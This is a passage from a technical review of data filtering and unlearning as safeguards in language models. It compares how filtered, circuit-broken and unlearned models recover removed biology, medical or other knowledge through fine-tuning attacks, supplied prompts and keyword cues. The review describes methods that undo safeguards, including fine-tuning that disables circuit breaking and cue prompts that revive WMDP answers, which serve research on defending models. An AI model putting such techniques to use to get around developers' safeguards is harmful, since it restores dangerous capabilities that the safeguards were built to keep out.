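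The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to turn the model's internal activations at right angles to their original direction when it processes text on the chosen subject, and to leave them unchanged on other text. Before any fine-tuning, it suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. The team then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Doshi and Stickland had seen the same kind of recovery when they fine-tuned models on general web pages after applying other unlearning methods.

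In these tests, filtering was weak against only one attack, which altered the models' internal activations while they read a question and raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The attack failed when the questions came without answer options, and the team suspects that it had made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this attack better than filtering alone.

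*Deep Ignorance* also tested adding false biology to the last phase of training, using two rewritten versions of the WMDP papers, one subtly wrong and one absurd. This made fine-tuning slightly slower to take effect, but often raised the filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions. Since false statements can't teach the right answers, the paper suggests that text resembling the subject matter may have helped the models spot plausible options.

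The 305 million tokens amount to 0.055 per cent of each model's pretraining text, and O'Brien and colleagues call this small in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred updates can almost certainly run several thousand. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be scarcer than computing power, since WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would mostly disappear for economic and institutional knowledge, because textbooks, statutes, court rulings and company reports are public and plentiful.

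### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford trained much smaller models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, on educational web pages with medical content filtered out. For models with 521 million weights, they varied the filter's threshold to remove from 3 to 50 per cent of the tokens. Filtering by token consistently harmed performance on biology less than filtering by document. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on medical text grew with model size. For the largest model, they report a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times from removing medical tokens, compared with about 30 times from filtering whole documents.

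That number is easy to misread. It concerns pretraining, and it says nothing about how much fine-tuning would bring the medicine back. The loss of the unfiltered models falls with computation C roughly as a power law,

$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C) \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

so one can read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do exactly as badly on medical text as a given filtered model. The slowdown is the ratio

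$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation spent on the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Each model was trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size, so computation grows with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the 1.8-billion-weight model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. With document filtering, it does about as well as one with 330 million.

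The multiple looks so large partly because loss falls slowly with computation. If α were 0.1, doubling the computation would lower the loss by only 7 per cent, and a loss 2.4 times as high would correspond to a 7,000-fold slowdown. The main series starts at 61 million weights, well above 22 million, so the exact multiple is probably less certain than that the gap is wide.

Loss on text could overstate the effect of loss masking, one of the two token-filtering methods, because loss masking leaves medical tokens out of that same loss during training. The largest models were therefore also trained to answer questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing examinations, and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering also reduced the correctness of free-form answers to common health questions by a factor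 of ten or more. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with medical tokens removed described a cold as "a lack of heat", which is what the word means in the text it had read.

The fine-tuning test measured how many tokens of PubMed, a large library of medical research papers, each model needed to reach parity. RMU, applied to a model trained on everything, was the quickest to undo. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. The RMU model recovered quickly even though its starting loss was three times as high as that of the token-removal model, while the filtered models improved gradually.

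Filtering beat unlearning, but by far less than one might expect from the 7,000 figure. Document filtering, the method closest to the one O'Brien and colleagues used, was only 1.5 times better than unlearning. As the models grew, reaching parity took a smaller share of the original pretraining under every method, and the share fell fastest for RMU. A larger filtered model is further behind on the missing subject but needs proportionally less text to catch up.

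A model trained with medical tokens removed still learned to refuse medical questions, though a developer might worry that it would not recognise them. After a little refusal training on health questions, it refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns the simpler distinction between words it has been trained on and words it hasn't.

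### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

*DETER* combines filtering with gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The team used a classifier to rank web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up a fifth of the corpus. The most medical of these pages, or 5 per cent of the corpus, became a forget set. Pretraining then ran as usual on the remaining text, except that after every 50 ordinary updates the model received one update of gradient ascent on the forget set. This adds about 2 per cent to the computation.

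The ordinary updates seem to act as a retain set, repairing general damage before the next gradient ascent step on medicine. Compared with six subtler ways of suppressing the subject, gradient ascent gave the best trade-off at 113 million weights.

The models came in four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, and were pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. The table shows how many tokens each version of the largest model needed to reach parity on PubMed. The shares and numbers of updates are calculated from these token counts, with 40,960 tokens per update.

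| Method, 1.03 billion weights | Tokens to parity | Share of pretraining tokens | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2 to 3 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | about 4 |
| Token filtering (removal) | 0.23 million | 0.0011% | 5 to 6 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.010% | about 51 |

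Models trained with suppression needed more tokens to relearn the knowledge than models trained with filtering alone, and the ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million weights to 4, 13.5 and finally 20. RMU stayed close to filtering at every size. At 521 million weights, gradient ascent during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed to reach parity to 13.5 times the number for filtering, while gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining raised it by only 6 per cent.

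All these attacks needed very little training, as the team acknowledges. Fifty updates take an afternoon at most, and every method reached parity within the attack. Even a 20-fold increase is therefore not much of a barrier, although it could become one if the factor kept growing with model size. Token filtering also did less well here than in the earlier study. Undoing it took 2.2 times as much text as undoing document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion weights. The models differed in size and the teams used different optimizers, so this is not a clean failure to replicate, but the advantage of token filtering clearly depends on the set-up.

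One of their side experiments suggests that a model's loss on release is a poor guide to how well a safeguard resists fine-tuning. An optimizer keeps a running record of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, a model with 113 million weights finished pretraining with a PubMed loss 10.99 above the unfiltered model's. With separate records, the loss was 0.47 above. In both cases, the safeguard took about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra loss from sharing the record vanished in the first few updates, and sharing did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The team used separate records in its main models.

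Suppression also worsens performance in neighbouring subjects. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, it raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.01 for token filtering. Starting suppression later in pretraining made relearning even harder, but at 521 million weights it hurt biology performance more, and starting at the very beginning kept about 85 per cent of the benefit.

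### Why the two results look so different

The unfiltered model's loss on PubMed is an easy target for filtered models to reach, because learning the phrasing of medical papers is enough to lower the loss. The unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages and was not fine-tuned on PubMed before its loss was used as the target, so only the filtered models got practice with the style of journal articles. They also started close to the target, since document filtering had raised the PubMed loss by only 0.21 at 1.03 billion weights. Two or three updates are very unlikely to have taught the model medicine.

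*DETER* tested this by asking each model medical questions when it first reached parity on text. The measure was again a loss, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. The figures show how much each model's loss exceeded that of the unfiltered model at 521 million weights.

| Method | Tokens to parity on text | Excess loss on medical questions, before fine-tuning | Excess loss at parity on text |
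|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

After fine-tuning had brought the document-filtered model level with the unfiltered model on running text, it was slightly worse at medical questions than before fine-tuning. An excess loss of 1.5 means that the model gives each token of the correct answer, on average, between a fifth and a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. The same thing happened with models of 113 and 224 million weights. The two headline results are therefore largely compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on questions, and filtered models match unfiltered ones on text long before they match them on questions.

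The RMU row shows that fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens largely reversed the effect of unlearning but not that of filtering. RMU had raised the loss on questions far above the level of filtering alone, and fine-tuning brought it back to about that level by removing the scrambling.

This is the only possible explanation that any team tested directly. The test stops at parity on text, so it doesn't show how many tokens would equalise the question scores, and the team reports it only for models up to 521 million weights. The team did continue fine-tuning its two largest models to 0.08 per cent of pretraining, which was 16 million tokens for the largest. That is a bigger share than the 0.055 per cent in the experiment with 305 million tokens. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, but token filtering had caught up with suppression.

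Model size probably can't explain the resistance of the 6.9-billion-weight models. Document-filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens to reach parity at 113 million weights and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, a slight drop even though pretraining grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford found a trend in the same direction. If it continued, a model of 6.9 billion weights would be easier to retrain, relative to its size. However, the three studies leave a gap between 1.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and the larger models were tested in a different way.

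The strength of the unfiltered model also matters, because it sets the target for relearning. A small model trained on 20 billion tokens of web pages knows little medicine, so it is easy to match. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP questions, which gave their filtered models a higher target. They chose the text for the last phase partly to raise that score. But the filtered models scored only about 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered one, which makes partial recovery hard to see. None of the teams varied the strength of the unfiltered model while holding the rest fixed.

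The breadth of the filtered subject is the explanation most relevant to economic knowledge, but it is also untested, because no team has run the same procedure on a narrow subject and a broad one. The biology topics in WMDP are narrow, and the facts behind the questions appear mainly in specialist papers, while medicine is broad and also appears in ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, and badly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They examined models from another project whose training data had been filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. How a particular payment network settles seems to be precise knowledge of this kind, but the knowledge that people will do things for money is spread across the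 corpus.

Finally, the attacks differed in strength. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, while the other two teams tuned it for each model. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests of this kind only put a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Better-chosen settings overcame RepNoise, and there is no reason to think filtering is exempt. The 305-million-token result may therefore partly reflect a mild attack. Repeating the experiment on the same models, which are public, could test this if the learning rate were tuned and both loss on text and scores on questions were recorded.

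### How filters leak

The phrase "trained without the knowledge" is not quite accurate for any of these models, because no filter catches everything. The *DETER* classifier removed 99 per cent of medical documents in a test sample, but only because the team set the threshold so low that 55 per cent of what it removed was not medical. The threshold that best balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in place.

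The 1 per cent of medical text that the filter missed is not negligible. If the filter removed a fifth of the corpus and 45 per cent of that was medical, then medicine made up about 9 per cent of the corpus, and the missed text about 0.09 per cent. For a model trained on 20.6 billion tokens, that is nearly 19 million tokens of medicine, about 190 times what the fine-tuning needed for parity on text. The estimate is crude because it treats all documents as the same length. But it suggests that the filtered model had already been trained on a good deal of text about illness and treatment before fine-tuning, which may be another reason it caught up so fast.

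The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in their tests, but here too about half of what it flagged was harmless. The test documents were largely research papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The team acknowledges this as a weakness of its labelled data, since the same facts can appear in texts that look nothing like papers.

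Short passages inside other texts are a bigger problem for document filters. Rathi and Radford counted medical tokens in their corpus of web pages and found that only about 23 per cent of documents contained none. More than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37 per cent of documents, and a tenth or less in the remaining 40 per cent or so. The documents their filter removes are only half medical by token count, so it discards about as much non-medical text as medical text. Documents with no trace of commerce or law are presumably rarer still, since many recipes mention prices and many biographies mention a contract.

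To see how much wrong labels matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their classifier's token labels and trained new models on the result. When errors were rare, a slight increase weakened the filter considerably, but once they were common, further errors made less difference. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and the reference labels were also noisy, so the 7,000-fold slowdown comes from an imperfect filter and a better one might produce a larger slowdown.

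Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by making it remove more text. Rathi and Radford found that with a very low threshold, even a bad classifier removes nearly all the unwanted text along with much of the rest, and that a sufficiently large model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. This approach reduces the model's general ability somewhat and assumes the developer has computation to spare. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered almost as well as those trained on token labels, which would help with subjects that have no token-level labels.

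In the same series, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective by the slowdown measure. A developer who decides late to filter out a subject therefore loses most of the benefit.

Some text passes the filters because of how researchers defined the knowledge to remove. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, drugs and procedures as medicine but left out healthcare policy, public health and pregnancy, so their models without medicine could still be trained on text about hospitals and insurers. O'Brien and colleagues gave their classifier documents on economics and law as examples of text to keep. Anyone filtering out institutional knowledge would instead have to remove text on policy, economics and law while keeping text on medicine, and decide what to do with an article about a hospital merger that also explains a disease.

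### Distilling a fresh model, or confining the subject to one part

Two other approaches try to get the robustness of filtering while depending less on the labels. One is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a model that had undergone unlearning. Unlearned knowledge may remain in the old model's weights, but if it no longer shows in the outputs, the new model should pick up little of it. Rathi and Radford report that such a copy can match a model trained only on harmless data. The evidence covers small models and short attacks, with at most 500 million weights and 500 fine-tuning updates, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Distillation is also expensive because the developer has to pretrain a second model.

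The other approach is localisation, which confines knowledge of a subject to a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a version called gradient routing, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Training on text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changes only a designated set of weights. After pretraining, the developer removes those weights, which should also remove the knowledge.

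Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. Once the designated part of the model begins to specialise, it may also learn the subject from documents the classifier missed, because they resemble those it already handles. With filtering, every missed document trains the whole model. *DETER* describes the later method as robust to fine-tuning and able to outperform filtering when labels are imperfect, but leaves it out of its own comparison and lists that test as future work. These studies therefore do not compare suppression and localisation directly.

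Localisation would also give the developer two models from a single training run, one with the removable part and one without. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for filtering, in which the public gets the filtered model and trusted users get a version that the developer has retrained on the missing subject. They expect this retraining to be fairly cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. It's hard to see how both could hold for long, since the attacker would be doing much the same retraining, and the main difference would be the developer's better supply of text.

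## Experiments that supply the removed knowledge in the prompt

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting a model doesn't require access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service. A prompt can bring back removed knowledge in two easily confused ways. It can cue knowledge that the weights still hold, or it can contain the knowledge, so that the model only has to read it.

Suppose a developer has removed the founding year of the World Health Organization from a model. The instruction "Pay close attention to the words World Health Organization" is a cue that doesn't mention 1948, so it can't help a model that has nothing to recall. If the model now answers "1948", it either had the year in its weights or guessed correctly. The sentence "The WHO has existed since 1948" supplies the year, so any model that reads well enough can copy it, even one that never learned it.

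Worked examples and hints can fall between the two because they may contain part of an answer, so the comparison with a model that never learned the subject is also important here.

### Why perfect removal may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that even perfectly removing knowledge from a model can't stop the model from using it. Through in-context learning, a model can do a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt without having trained on it. A user can therefore use the prompt to supply knowledge that the developer removed or that the model never had, which they call ununlearning.

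Their formal version takes an original model M, the data X̂ that carry the unwanted knowledge, and an unlearning method that turns M into M̂. The claim is that a user can find a prompt for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

This means that the unlearned model, given the prompt, behaves on the unwanted material much as the original model did without the prompt. The formula has no term for the quality of the unlearning method. Even after retraining from scratch without X̂, which is the most thorough removal possible, the prompt might still restore the behaviour, so a better unlearning method would not solve the problem.

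Their example is a model that knows six basic concepts: ears, eyes, tails, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "striped", and the model could no longer recognise zebras.

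The argument applies to unlearning meant to control what a model can do, but not to unlearning done for privacy, because a model that repeats what a user has just typed has leaked nothing. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter prompts and answers, though they concede that filters are limited because the harm in a question can depend on the text around it. Developers can also train the model to treat a subject as forbidden, but they have to foresee the harmful uses, and users can learn from a refusal which information is worth looking for.

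They ran no experiments, and their argument depends on two assumptions. One is that somebody has the text to put in the prompt. One sentence is enough for tigers, but a craft that takes many manuals to explain needs a long prompt, and whoever assembles it has to know which pages matter. A person who can already write the full explanation gains little from a model that repeats it. The gain is larger when the model draws conclusions that the person couldn't, or when a search tool finds the text for someone who didn't know what to look for.

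The other premise is that the model can use the text. The tiger example works because the developer removed one concept and left the concepts it is built from, whereas a broad filter removes many of those too. A passage that explains influenza by comparing it with a cold might not help Rathi and Radford's model much, because it interpreted a cold as a lack of heat. So the argument is strongest for narrow removals and for subjects built from everyday ideas, such as much of commerce. In factoring, for example, a firm sells its unpaid invoices at a discount to get cash sooner. A model that has learned what a sale, a debt and a discount are needs only that definition to use the term.

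### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second premise on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers that they also used for fine-tuning. Each question was supposed to have a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model then answered the questions without the abstracts (closed-book) and with them (open-book).

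The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the specialist papers from their training but had left their general ability to find an answer in a paragraph. The questions had to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract, though, so the test measured reading much more than reasoning. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine a dozen papers or notice that one of them is wrong. The tiger example involves that sort of reasoning, so the test supports the argument only for single facts. Single facts can matter a great deal in economic life, and documents normally state facts such as which office grants a permit or what a supplier charges.

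Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt included the abstract, because text on the targeted subject triggers the diversion of activations. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model produced a model that had little of the biology knowledge in its weights and could not use that knowledge when the prompt supplied it.

This combination failed in every case when the team fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract. Fine-tuning probably disabled the circuit breaking, as training on ordinary Wikipedia articles had already done, and the abstract then supplied the knowledge that the filter had kept out. Blocking a model from using information in the prompt is therefore useful mainly when attackers can't access the weights.

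The team also tried prompts with 16 example questions and answers that were not part of the test. These examples can show a model how the questions work, but they shouldn't contain the answers to the test questions. On the multiple-choice questions, filtered models resisted these prompts better than the unfiltered model but less well than models with circuit breaking. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them robust to these prompts.

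O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little when it looks up harmful information with a search tool, because the person asking could have used the same tool without the model. This is convincing for questions like those in their test, where the main difficulty is finding the right page. It is less convincing when the model can read far more pages than a person could in the same time, or can combine facts that the person would not have connected. The argument also assumes that the danger comes from a human user. A developer who wants an alloy-designing system to know nothing about hiring or payments is worried about what the system itself might do, and that risk remains even if a human could have found the same page.

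They also see an advantage in filtering's failure to stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. A company that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user is working with it. This is easier to reverse than retraining a special version for trusted users, since the company can cut off the database at once. The approach depends on the material being hard to get elsewhere, because untrusted users could paste in anything they found themselves, which for company law or accounting would be nearly everything.

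### Unlearned models that cannot use what they are shown

Other unlearning methods also unintentionally impair a model's ability to use the removed knowledge when it appears in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defect. It focuses on harmless but protected text, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a customer's own records. The law may require a company to remove such text from a model's weights, but a user may still paste it into a prompt and expect a sensible answer.

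In one experiment, researchers used six methods to make Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B unlearn 5 per cent of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The models then answered questions about the forgotten authors with and without a passage that stated the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the replies right or wrong and agreed with a human marker on 117 of 120 sampled replies.

All six unlearning methods made Gemma worse at using the passage, reducing its performance by 15.5 to 100 per cent. In one example, the passage gave Karachi as the city where the author Hina Ameen grew up. When asked where she grew up, the model unlearned with NPO, a milder method related to gradient ascent, answered Tokyo, and the RMU model produced repeated fragments.

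Peng and colleagues attribute this to how the methods work. NPO lowers the probability of the correct answer given the question, and the penalty carries over to prompts that contain the answer. RMU's scrambling recurs when the forgotten words appear in a passage. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted answers instead of penalising the old ones, harmed reading the least but also removed the least knowledge.

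Their remedy adds a third term to the usual pair of forgetting and retaining:

$$J = -\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_c C$$

The λs set the weight of each term. C is the average, over the forget set, of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{old}})$$

where P_new and P_old are the output probabilities of the model in training and of the original model, when the prompt holds both a question and the passage that answers it. D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The new term therefore penalises the model when, with the passage in view, it answers differently from the original.

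The table gives the share of answers marked correct.

| Model and method | No passage, standard | No passage, with the new term | With passage, standard | With passage, with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
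| Qwen3 8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The new term almost completely restored the models' ability to use knowledge supplied in the prompt. It weakened forgetting only slightly, although both NPO models scored six points higher when answering from memory. In one example, the RMU model with the new term also handled a paraphrased passage and one that gave an author's name in three parts. Scores fell when the team placed the answer in a long paragraph or next to contradictory statements, but they stayed well above those of the standard methods.

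The team repeated the experiment on sales contracts between companies. With the relevant text in the prompt, Gemma answered 25 per cent of questions about the contracts between companies A and B correctly after unlearning them with RMU, and 100 per cent when the training had included the new term. For the contracts between A and C, the figures were 0 and 80 per cent. All the scores are multiples of 5 per cent, so each set probably had only about twenty questions. Small differences therefore mean little, but the largest effects are far too big to be noise.

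The RMU rows show that a closed-book test reveals little about how a model will perform when given documents. One version of Gemma scored 0.00 both from memory and with a passage, while another scored 0.01 from memory and 0.99 with a passage. The second version almost exactly fits the formula of Shumailov and colleagues, since it has apparently lost the facts but behaves like the original model when someone supplies them. Its developers trained it to do this.

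A developer should want that for copyrighted or personal text. A developer trying to keep a system away from commerce might prefer a model that can't use the passage, but a system that prints fragments whenever a catalogue mentions a forgotten company is of little use. If the block resembles the one that circuit breaking produced, some fine-tuning would remove it.

### Cueing what the weights still hold

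Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, showed how much a cue alone can recover. They first worked out which words in a question the original model relied on. To do this they deleted each token x_i from the question x in turn and measured how much the log probability of the answer y fell:

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

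The key tokens are those whose deletion hurt most. One question, from a set of BBC news stories, asked what pay rise nurses and other staff in NHS Scotland had accepted from April 2023. The original model answered 6.5 per cent. The unlearned model answered 7 per cent and no longer relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland" that had supported the right answer. Across six unlearning methods, models still relied on the key tokens in 70 per cent of the news questions they still answered correctly, but in only 35 per cent of those they now got wrong. The pattern was much weaker on the WMDP biology questions, at 24 and 18 per cent.

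The team then added a short instruction to each question, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", which repeated words from the question and supplied no new fact. They tried various subsets of the key tokens, taking the model's single most probable answer each time. For comparison, they left the question unchanged and sampled several answers from the model, which can turn up a correct answer that the model ranks low. The table shows the share of forgotten answers recovered, averaged over the six methods.

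| Forgotten material | Random sampling | Emphasis on key words |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news stories | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology questions | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Recovery varied widely by unlearning method. On the news stories, emphasis recovered 9.5 per cent of the answers after RMU and 83.3 per cent after a method that overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

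An outsider could not easily use this technique, because finding the key tokens requires the model from before the unlearning. Some of the reported recoveries may also be lucky guesses. Five key tokens can form 31 subsets, and if success with any of them counts as a recovery, a model that changes its guess with the wording has many chances at a four-option question. The WMDP figure is therefore weaker evidence than the news figure, since a model is unlikely to guess an answer like 6.5 per cent by chance. Running the same prompts on a model that had never been trained on the stories would separate lucky guesses from recall. Even allowing generously for chance, a large share of the "forgotten" news was still in the weights, and repeating a few words was enough to recover it.

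Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, got the opposite result. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an older open model, unlearn scientific abstracts and program code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 per cent to zero. Paraphrasing the prompts raised it to 0.03 per cent, as did adding a standard opening text designed to get round a model's refusals. Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it to 0.01 per cent. Fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to 78.2 per cent.

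The model was probably too damaged for any prompt to work, so this result is weak evidence that prompts can't revive unlearned knowledge. In a run of the same 100 requests with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the text the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent. The model's score on a five-option test of common sense fell to 19.6 per cent, about what guessing gives. The fine-tuning result shows that the knowledge, or most of what the model needed to regain it, had still survived.

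When Zhang and colleagues trained slightly longer than the recommended settings, their models began to ignore the whole prompt and produce nonsense. They tracked each method at five points during unlearning, and no method reached a point where cues recovered little and the model still worked properly. A failed cue is therefore good evidence of removal only if the model can still answer other questions.

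### What lasts after the conversation

A prompt does not change the weights, so a filtered model that passed the open-book test would fail the same questions in a new conversation without the abstracts. Fine-tuning has to be done only once because its effect carries over to every later conversation. A developer can also undo the effect of a prompt by clearing it, which is much easier than finding and removing something from the weights.

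How much a model can learn from a prompt depends partly on how much text the prompt can hold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens for fine-tuning, about three thousand novels' worth and far too much for a prompt. But the filtered model in *DETER* needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting it, and many current models can take a prompt of that length. It is an open question whether reading that much text would help a filtered model as much as training on it. Knowledge supplied in a prompt may also last a long time, since a system that works on one project for weeks can keep much of what it has read in its context throughout.

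Knowledge from a prompt can remain available after the conversation if it is stored. Software can save notes or documents and put them back into later prompts, as the memory features of many products do. The developer can also fine-tune the model on a record of the conversation, so that the knowledge is stored in the weights.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to create an artificial student for people to practise teaching, because a model that is only instructed to act like a beginner tends to slip back into expert answers. They had Mistral 7B unlearn Python programming using up to 903 multiple-choice questions on 16 concepts, and tested it on 730 other questions on the same concepts. Accuracy fell from about 85 per cent in the original model to about 75 per cent after the lightest unlearning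 and below 50 per cent after the heaviest.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then acted as a coach. The pupil answered a question and explained its choice, a judge model assessed both, and the coach corrected the mistakes. If the pupil had not mastered the question, the team fine-tuned it on the dialogue and the coach's feedback and asked the question again. Coaching recovered part of the lost accuracy at every level of unlearning, and the gains were steadier than those from fine-tuning on the original questions and answers. The advantage was clearest after light or moderate unlearning. Neither method brought the pupil back to the original model's level, and the gap grew as more was unlearned.

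Song and colleagues describe this as genuine conceptual change, which the evidence only partly supports. The pupil was retrained on feedback about a question and then given the same question again, so some of the improvement during the lessons may come from memorizing the coach's answer. DeepSeek also rewrote the pupil's replies to improve their grammar and tone, which may have made the explanations look better than they were.

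In one lesson, the pupil first answered that Python's "raise … from" statement hides the original error from users for security. After the coaching, it correctly answered that the statement links the new error to the old one to help with debugging. The coach's explanation was available to the pupil as soon as it entered the prompt, while fine-tuning on the dialogue could carry the correction into the next conversation.

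## Why suppressed knowledge returns: mathematical models and measurements inside networks

Relearning a few words of a forgotten language can seem to bring back other words, and simple neural networks show the same effect. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) calls this free-lunch learning. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on a non-standard keyboard, had time to forget them, and then relearned some of them. They also improved on the positions they had not practised again. Stone and Jupp point out that not every study finds this effect, and showing people part of a learned list often makes them recall less of the rest.

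Networks store each association across all their weights. Relearning some associations therefore moves the weights back towards their old values, which can help restore the others. A model with only two facts is enough to work out when this happens.

### Two overlapping facts

Suppose a network turns each question into a vector x, a list of numbers, and has a weight vector w with the same number of entries. Its answer is w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Let x₁ and x₂, the vectors for two questions, each have length 1, with an overlap x₁·x₂ of 0.6. An overlap of 1 would mean the vectors are identical, and 0 would mean they have nothing in common.

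The original weights answer both questions correctly. Damage then adds a vector v to the weights, which produces an error of v·x₁ on fact 1 and v·x₂ on fact 2. Training on fact 2 moves the weights only along x₂, because the gradient of its error points that way, and it stops once the answer is right. This subtracts (v·x₂)x₂ from the weights, so the error on fact 1 becomes

$$v \cdot x_1 - 0.6\,(v \cdot x_2) = v \cdot (x_1 - 0.6\,x_2)$$

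How much smaller this is depends on the damage. If v is random and equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared error is proportional to the squared length of the vector that multiplies v. That squared length was 1 before relearning, and afterwards it is

$$1 - 2(0.6)(0.6) + 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

Relearning fact 2 has therefore cut the expected squared error on fact 1 to 64 per cent, although the training never mentioned fact 1.

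Gradient ascent on two texts pushes the weights along the vectors of both, so unlearning is better modelled as v = −c(x₁ + x₂), where c is the strength of the push, than as random damage. The error on each fact is then −1.6c. Relearning fact 2 adds 0.6 × 1.6c, or 0.96c, to the answer on fact 1, which leaves an error of −0.64c, 40 per cent of what it was.

With zero overlap, relearning fact 2 changes nothing about fact 1, whatever the damage.

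Relearning can also make things worse. Stone and Jupp studied forgetting in which all the weights shrink towards zero. In the two-fact model, suppose each right answer is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the two answers agree, relearning fact 2 cuts the error on fact 1 to 40 per cent, but if they differ, the error grows to 160 per cent. The average squared error is

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 1.6^2}{2} = 1.36$$

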